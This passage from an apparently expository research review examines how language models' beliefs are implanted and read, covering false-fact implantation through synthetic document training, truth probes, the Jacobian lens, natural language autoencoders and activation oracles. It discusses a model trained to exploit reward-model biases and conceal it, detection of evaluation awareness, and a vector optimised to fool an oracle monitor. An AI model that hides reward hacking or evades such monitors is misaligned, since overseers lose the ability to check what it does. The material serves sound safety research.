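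They tested generality with tasks that depended indirectly on the implanted claim. For example, a model that believed cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F might have to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to criticise a text containing the claim, or had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also used probes to compare the model's activations on implanted claims and genuine facts.

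Prompted models used the false facts in indirect tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a fact but not a coherent belief. Models trained on documents did well both in indirect tasks and under pressure, unless the claim was plainly absurd. Qwen3-32B, trained this way on six of the false facts, mostly kept to them even after up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning.

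The results for document training depended on how plausible the claim was. The last column of the table refers to a probe designed to tell false implanted claims from true statements:

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under pressure | Probe for false implanted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly kept | Missed all of them |
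| Event before the data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly kept | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly kept | Detected |
| Contradicts basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often abandoned | Detected |

The success with later events is less impressive because the unmodified model often gave answers consistent with those claims anyway. A model can also apply an implanted belief inconsistently. The model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training had evidently added a new disposition without removing the old one, and the prompt determined which took effect.

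AlphaEdit may have failed because beliefs are too widely distributed for a targeted edit, or because it received only single sentences while document training used thousands of varied texts. Slocum and colleagues found that this variety was a key reason document training generalised better than training on paraphrases of the description. Training on the same documents but changing only one layer would show whether the location of the change also matters.

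### What the probes compare

Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of linear probe. They trained the standard probe on the edited model's last-token activations for 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They applied it to pairs of answers, one matching the implanted claim and the other matching the original fact. An implant counted as successful if the probe classified the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

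By this measure, prompting and document training both succeeded with most claims, but not the most absurd ones. But prompted models often dropped the claims when challenged, so the probe can't distinguish a belief that the model keeps when challenged from a claim that it accepts only while the prompt supports it. This fits the earlier evidence that truth directions respond to premises and conversations.

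For the stricter probe, in the table's last column, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same Llama 3.1 8B model and added 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included implanted true facts so that the probe could not simply detect which facts came from synthetic documents.

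This probe can detect a false claim even if the model doesn't disbelieve it. Some of the features behind one such probe responded to hypothetical scenarios or to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up this difference in style.

When the probe fails to flag a false claim, this shows only that it found no sign of falsehood that the claim shares with other topics. Slocum and colleagues go too far in calling such a claim linearly indistinguishable from genuine knowledge. The model could mark the false claim about Indonesia with a direction that it uses for nothing else. A probe trained on the other 59 topics would not learn to use that direction, so it would miss this linear sign of falsehood.

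Both probes therefore classify statements as true or false rather than identify particular beliefs. The experimenter supplies the claim about Indonesia, and the probe applies a direction fitted to statements about other subjects. The evidence that the model has that specific belief comes mainly from its outputs about Indonesia in other contexts.

### Effects on other beliefs

If beliefs share weights, implanting one may disturb others. A small experiment in a forum post tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its author trained them on documents for three false claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and mathematical results that depend on where one is. A truth probe then gave the probability of each implanted claim, of 20 statements that it made more likely, and of their negations. The table shows the average changes in probability:

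| Implanted claim | Model | The claim itself | Likely consequences | Negations of the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, the change spread more consistently to related statements, but unrelated beliefs also changed more. In the larger model, unrelated beliefs were fairly stable, and only the change to the mathematics claim clearly affected beliefs about its consequences. The comparison covered three claims, with 20 statements in each group, so it is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

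Training on falsehoods also brought the probe's scores for ordinary true and false statements closer together. In the 8B model, the gap fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary dialogue barely changed the gap, but training on genuine mathematics texts reduced it to 0.75. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from training on unusual text rather than from the falsehoods.

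Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that training a model separately on documents about each fact impaired its ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones. Their alternative, which largely avoided this problem, was to train Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put facts that the model had never trained on in the tag. The model treated the new fact as its own knowledge on 9 per cent of simple questions before training, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

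Much of this rise reflects a change in how the model presented the fact. An answer counted only if it did not cite the tag or the prompt, and the original model nearly always cited one of them when it accepted a fact. But the trained model also produced fewer internal signs of falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger translated activations from its middle layers into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these terms appeared much more often with a false fact than without one. In the trained model, they appeared about as rarely for a false fact as for a true one. The trained model still held its position less well on adversarial questions than models trained on the individual fact.

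The trained model can thus behave as if it believed a fact that its weights don't store. The weights store a general disposition to accept whatever is in the tag, and the fact comes from the prompt. Asking the same question without the tag would distinguish this from a belief stored in the weights, which a probe applied only to the original prompt can't do.

### Distributed over neurons, tokens, layers or weights

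The evidence is much stronger for some senses of "distributed" than for others. Facts are distributed over neurons, at least in Network A's hidden patterns and in the keys and values that ROME uses. Facts distributed this way can still be represented linearly, since ROME retrieves a value by multiplying a key by a matrix.

For short prompts, tracing finds the strongest effects at the end of the subject's name and the end of the prompt, which gives little reason to think that recall of a simple fact is spread evenly over tokens. The evidence for distribution over layers is stronger, because changes in wording move the traced layer and ROME can change the same answer at many layers. However, the editing results show that many layers can control the answer, and only a few of them may store it.

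Network A is the clearest case of weights shared between facts, and the damage to other beliefs suggests that language models share weights too. Facts that share weights can still be separable. In the two-fact memory, every weight helps store both facts, yet either fact can be removed alone. ROME comes close to this for associations such as the Eiffel Tower's location, but its edits don't carry over to the reverse question. These experiments have not yet isolated a separable part of the weights for a whole belief, including its paraphrases and consequences. Document training can change such a belief, but it doesn't reveal which of the changed weights hold it.

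## Reading beliefs without fitting a direction for each one

Most of the methods so far start from labelled examples, so the experimenter has to know what to look for. Chalmers sets a more ambitious goal called thought logging, which is to record all of a model's most relevant propositional attitudes over time, including beliefs that nobody thought to test for. Several methods already turn activations into features, words or sentences without contrast pairs. They differ in whether they recover propositions or only the concepts in them.

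### A dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, d₁ to dₘ, from unlabelled activations. The dictionary is overcomplete, which means that it has more directions than an activation has numbers. In a common version, an encoder gives each direction a strength zᵢ, which is zero for most of them and never negative, and a decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

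Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second makes the code sparse by penalising the total strength of the features it uses.

Suppose *Alice* has the direction (1, 0), *deceives* has (0, 1), and the activation is (3, 4). The two features can rebuild the activation with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) could rebuild it with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours a separate feature for a combination that occurs often enough to justify a place in the dictionary.

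A sparse autoencoder could have a feature for a claim that appears very often in text but, as Chalmers argues, not for every claim. For most propositions, it would return a list of concepts, and someone would still have to work out how they combine.

### One direction for every word

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary with one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the directions that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

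A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the inputs are the numbers in the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and the outputs are the numbers in the final layer at the same token or a later one, t′. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over tokens and over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, t)

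The model multiplies its final vector by a matrix W to get a score for every token. The product WJ therefore has one row per token, and the row for "spider" is the direction in which a small change raises that token's score fastest on average.

The averaging separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one context. Suppose a push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt, and raises the score of "eight" by 3 in the one prompt in a hundred that asks about legs. The average effects are 1 and 0.03, so the lens labels the direction "spider". Averaging over contrast pairs has a similar effect.

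Since there are more tokens than dimensions, many different sums of these directions could produce the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sum of only a few directions, usually no more than 25, and allow no negative strengths. This sum is the part of the activation in what they call the J-space. They compare the J-space to a global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes a small part of the brain's activity available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

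The main tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps gave the intended answer on 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

To find out whether the workspace has a special role, they also obtained concept vectors without the lens and split each one into a workspace part and a remainder. They then repeated two experiments with each part. In one, the model named an item it had chosen, such as a sport, and in the other it answered two-step questions. The table shows how often swapping in another concept changed the outcome as intended:

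| Swapped component | Named item (new item among the top five outputs) | Two-step question (new answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Workspace part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the workspace held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The workspace part contained only about 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of the concept vectors in the first experiment and 10 to 15 per cent in the second, so its effect was much larger than one would expect from that share.

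Other information affects the model's output from outside the workspace. When asked after a Spanish passage for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez if "Spanish" was replaced with "French". But it still continued the passage in Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging a text's sentiment.

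These experiments show that the model uses the concepts, but they don't isolate beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and in their example the model gave the right answers for China. The swap changed which country the model looked up, while its beliefs about China still came from its weights. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't reveal how the model binds these concepts together, and that the workspace may have structure the lens cannot detect.

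### Who treated whom

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether the workspace records who does what to whom in Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and the instruction-trained Gemma-3-27B-IT. Their 2,400 sentences described three pairs of people: a doctor and a nurse, a teacher and a student, and a driver and a passenger. In each group of four sentences, one person, the target, either acted or was acted on, and came either first or second.

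They illustrate the design with a doctor and a lawyer. After each sentence came the question "Who treated someone?", and they measured how strongly the model favoured "doctor" over "lawyer":

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Acts | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Acts | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Is acted on | −1.00 |
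| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Is acted on | −2.38 |

The sign always matches the doctor's role, so the model has the information it needs to answer.

Dawlah and colleagues then took the activation about three-quarters of the way through the layers and split it into a workspace part, built from 16 lens directions, and the remainder. They trained linear probes on each to predict the target's role. As a control, they also projected the activations onto 16 random dimensions, because a probe on the full residual stream has far more numbers to work with. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models, where 0.5 is chance:

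| Source of the activations | Same pair of people, last token | New pair, last token | New pair, token of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 0.975–0.989 | 0.283 | 0.594–0.644 |
| Remainder outside the workspace | 0.949–0.984 | 0.281 | 0.603–0.626 |
| Random subspace | 0.589–0.643 | Below chance | 0.575–0.713 |
| Workspace | 0.573–0.587 | 0.320 | 0.510–0.524 |

The first column shows the paper's main result. At the end of the sentence, a linear probe can identify who acted almost perfectly, but it recovers very little of this from the workspace. Nonlinear probes on the workspace didn't beat the random subspace either. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that a monitor based on the lens would respond much the same way to a model planning to deceive its user and to a user planning to deceive the model.

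The comparison with the random subspace isn't quite even, because the subspace's 16 dimensions were the same for every sentence, while the 16 lens directions could change between sentences. A fixed set may be easier for a linear probe to use. But this difference can't explain why the remainder alone did nearly as well as the full stream. That result shows that the role information doesn't depend on the workspace part.

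### Why success within a pair is not a general role direction

The second column, however, shows accuracy when a probe trained on two of the pairs classified sentences about the third. At the last token, accuracy was well below chance for every source, including the full residual stream. A probe that had learned a general direction for "the target acts" should have transferred to the third pair.

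An invented example shows how a probe can succeed on every pair and still fail this way. Suppose that the last token's activation is r·nᵢ, where r is +1 if the target acts and −1 if not, and nᵢ is a direction specific to pair i. Let the three directions be

n₁ = (1, 0), n₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), n₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

A separate probe for each pair classifies every sentence about that pair correctly. But n₁ + n₂ = (0.5, 0.87) = −n₃, so a probe trained on the first two pairs misclassifies every sentence about the third. The same happens whichever pair the experimenter leaves out. No general role direction exists in this example.

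Dawlah and colleagues attribute the reversal to how they set up the probes, since it affects every source. That may be right, but then the last-token results give no evidence of a general role direction that the workspace could lack. A probe for one pair only has to distinguish sentences in which the doctor treats the nurse from those in which the nurse treats the doctor. It could do this with a direction for that event, or with something simpler, such as how unusual the event is. A direction for the event would be closer to an idea-level representation than a general role direction would be. Experimenters could look for an event direction by testing the doctor-nurse probe on paraphrases of the same event and on other events involving the same two people.

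The accuracy checks at other layers are inconclusive. At one layer of Gemma-3-12B, the workspace scored 0.323 and the random subspace 0.322, but both scores are below chance, so we can conclude little from the tie.

The evidence is better at the target's own token, where probes on the full stream and the remainder scored modestly above chance on new pairs, while those on the workspace stayed close to 0.5. The scores may be modest partly because information only flows forwards, so at "doctor" the model can't yet distinguish "The doctor treated the lawyer" from "The doctor was treated by the lawyer". If all the constructions work this way, a probe would have to guess whenever the target comes first, and could be right at most about 75 per cent of the time.

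### Pushing on the role and removing the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by steering. They measured the effect by the gap between the log odds when the target acts and when it is acted on. In the example about the doctor and the lawyer, the averages are +8.56 and −1.69, so the gap is 10.25. Steering that only makes "doctor" more likely might add 1 to the log odds for every sentence and leave the gap unchanged. If steering instead made the model treat the doctor as the one who acted, the log odds would rise much more for sentences in which the doctor is acted on than for the others, and the gap would shrink.

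The direction to push along was the average gradient of the model's preference for the target's name. In Gemma-3-12B, pushing one way raised the log odds of the target by 0.94 and pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, while a random direction had almost no effect. But in all three models, the gap changed no more than it did with the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. So pushing affected which name the model gave, but there was no sign that it changed the roles themselves.

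This null result is weak evidence. To check their editing method, Dawlah and colleagues swapped the lens directions of two people, such as a doctor and a nurse. The swap should have raised the probability of the other person by at least 0.05, but the largest rise was 0.0048. They acknowledge that the edits may have been too weak. The formulas also fit the pushed direction to the whole residual stream, with no step to keep it within the workspace, so the test reveals little about the workspace in particular.

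Finally, they removed the ten strongest lens directions and measured how much more this harmed performance on questions about roles than on questions about which person matched a professional cue. Removing them at the target's token in Gemma-3-27B-IT lowered accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 per cent. The margin on role questions shrank by about 27 percentage points more than the margin on the comparison questions. When they removed random directions instead, the difference was less than 1 point. Three versions of the lens gave similar results.

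Qwen3.6-27B showed no such effect. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on roles also fell at the target's token, from 88 to 74 per cent, but accuracy on the comparison questions fell too, so the drop can't be attributed to binding. The affected model is the larger Gemma and the only one of the three with instruction training, and the experiment can't show whether size or instruction training matters. The workspace can therefore contribute to working out the roles in at least one model, even though a probe can't read the roles from it. It may hold the concept *doctor*, which the model needs for binding, while the role itself is stored elsewhere.

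### Sentences that reconstruct an activation

A sentence can state who did what, which a list of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to translate activations into text and back. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token's initial vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to reproduce the activation. If z is the text that the verbalizer writes for h, the loss is the average of

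‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic treat an explanation as good if the activation can be accurately reconstructed from it. They first trained both copies of the model on summaries of ordinary documents to keep the explanations readable. After further training to reduce the loss, the reconstructions explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

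Sentences can support a good reconstruction of an activation and still be false. Suppose the direction recording who deceives whom accounts for 1 per cent of the activation's variance, and an explanation with the right roles explains 70 per cent. Reversing the roles would change the component along that direction from v to −v. This error of 2v adds 4 × 1 per cent to the unexplained variance, so the reversed explanation would still explain 66 per cent. The training signal for getting the proposition right can therefore be small even if the proposition is very important.

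Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often contained false claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For example, an explanation might correctly say that a passage was about the records of a Korean dynasty but name a source the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, and deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. But the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

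They also checked whether the explanations contained a private code between the two copies. Paraphrasing the explanations, translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

Editing the explanations gives the most direct evidence that they describe something the model uses. In one test, the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited version, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change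 to the activation. The edit reversed a claim about even numbers and didn't mention odd ones, so it can't have worked merely by making the edited word more likely.

The result is narrow. They describe the behaviour as brittle, and it appeared not to replicate through the public version of the model. The edit also replaced one concept with another, so it did not test binding. A test of binding would have to keep the words and swap the roles, for example by changing "the user deceives the model" to "the model deceives the user", and then show that the model's answers to later questions changed to match.

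### A belief about being tested

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for one proposition, that the model is being evaluated. They generated explanations at 50 random tokens of each response from Opus 4.6, and another model judged whether any of them expressed awareness of being evaluated. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware. In 7 of these 10, the model never said that it was being tested. Only 2 of 50 transcripts of real coding work counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

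The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic. This supports the claim that the explanations track something about the model's view of its situation. But, as they point out, the measure doesn't give a degree of belief, because whether a transcript counts as showing awareness depends on how many tokens they sample.

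Another test used a model with an implanted belief. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Later training taught the model to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent with access to the natural language autoencoder could sometimes discover that the model knew of these biases, even without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

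The verbalizer appears to have recovered a proposition from the activation, but it could have produced much of that proposition from its own weights. It began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the invented study. The activation may have represented little more than chocolate and recipes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note the general problem that a verbalizer might make inferences that go beyond what the activation encodes.

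A stricter test would implant a belief, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, in the target model but not in the verbalizer. If the verbalizer then output the false temperature when given the target model's activations on a text that didn't state it, the information must have come from the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report informally that these autoencoders transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, so the test should be feasible.

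### Asking an oracle

An activation oracle is a model that answers specific questions about an activation, rather than giving an open-ended description of it. Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach in *LatentQA*, training a model on activations paired with questions and answers. The correct answers came from the prompts that produced the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) added other training tasks, including predicting the text around an activation, and tested the oracles on material very different from their training data. More varied training consistently improved the results. In one example, they had trained a model to make a user guess the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle revealed both the secret word and the model's goal.

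An oracle can also answer correctly without reading the model's belief. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. For example, an oracle might be given an activation from "Paris is in Japan" and asked whether the model believes the sentence. It could reconstruct the sentence and answer "No" from its own knowledge of geography. It would then give the same answer, wrongly, about a model that had come to believe that Paris was in Japan.

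The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 per cent, and the oracles sometimes gave confident but made-up explanations. The team considers false claims harder to spot in these answers than in an unprompted description, because the oracle can produce a plausible story about whatever the question mentions.

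A forum post, *Dreaming Vectors*, tested whether an oracle could report a concept that had no effect on the model. The author asked an oracle for Gemma 2 9B what group of animals the model was thinking about, and adjusted an initially random vector until the oracle answered "Bird" with over 99 per cent probability. Adding a scaled-up version of this vector to Gemma's activations changed the model's list of five animals to sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal and wren.

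The author then searched for a second vector that had an equal effect on the oracle's answers but changed Gemma's final-layer activations as little as possible on neutral prompts. On those prompts, the average squared change was 1.5, compared with 52 for the first vector. With the second vector added, Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. Gemma still listed no birds when the author made the vector more than three times as strong, although the text became incoherent.

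The oracle's answer was compatible with both a strong effect on behaviour and no visible effect. The pattern held in three attempts, but it appeared reliably only for birds, and the author tested only one small model. An optimiser built the vector to fool the oracle, so the result doesn't show how often oracles make this mistake on ordinary activations. It does show that a fluent and confident answer isn't evidence that the model uses what the oracle reports.

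### Information that one method cannot reach

With these methods, "inaccessible" can mean several more things. The roles in Dawlah and colleagues' sentences were almost entirely inaccessible through the workspace, but a linear probe could read them from the rest of the activation. So if the Jacobian lens doesn't find a proposition, that isn't evidence that the model encodes the proposition nonlinearly. The lens may also miss a concept because no single token names it.

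Whether a model brings information into its workspace can also depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage with lines of roughly equal length. When the model only had to continue the passage, it broke its lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When they asked for the length of a line, number words appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines in the other task. The model had used the line length to continue the passage without bringing it into the workspace, and brought it in when a question required it. A thought log taken during the continuation task would not have included the line length, even though the model could have reported it.

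The choice of layer also matters. In the model with the implanted study, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer produced references to reward models. One trained two-thirds of the way through the layers did not, although its output often mentioned specific biases.

Some information may be impossible for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which other interpretability methods can detect even if the model can't describe it. They also suggest that natural language autoencoders may read nonlinear codes that linear probes miss, because the verbalizer is a large nonlinear network. They didn't test this. A test would require finding a proposition that the model uses but linear probes can't read at any relevant token, then showing that the verbalizer reports it when it couldn't have inferred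 it from the text.
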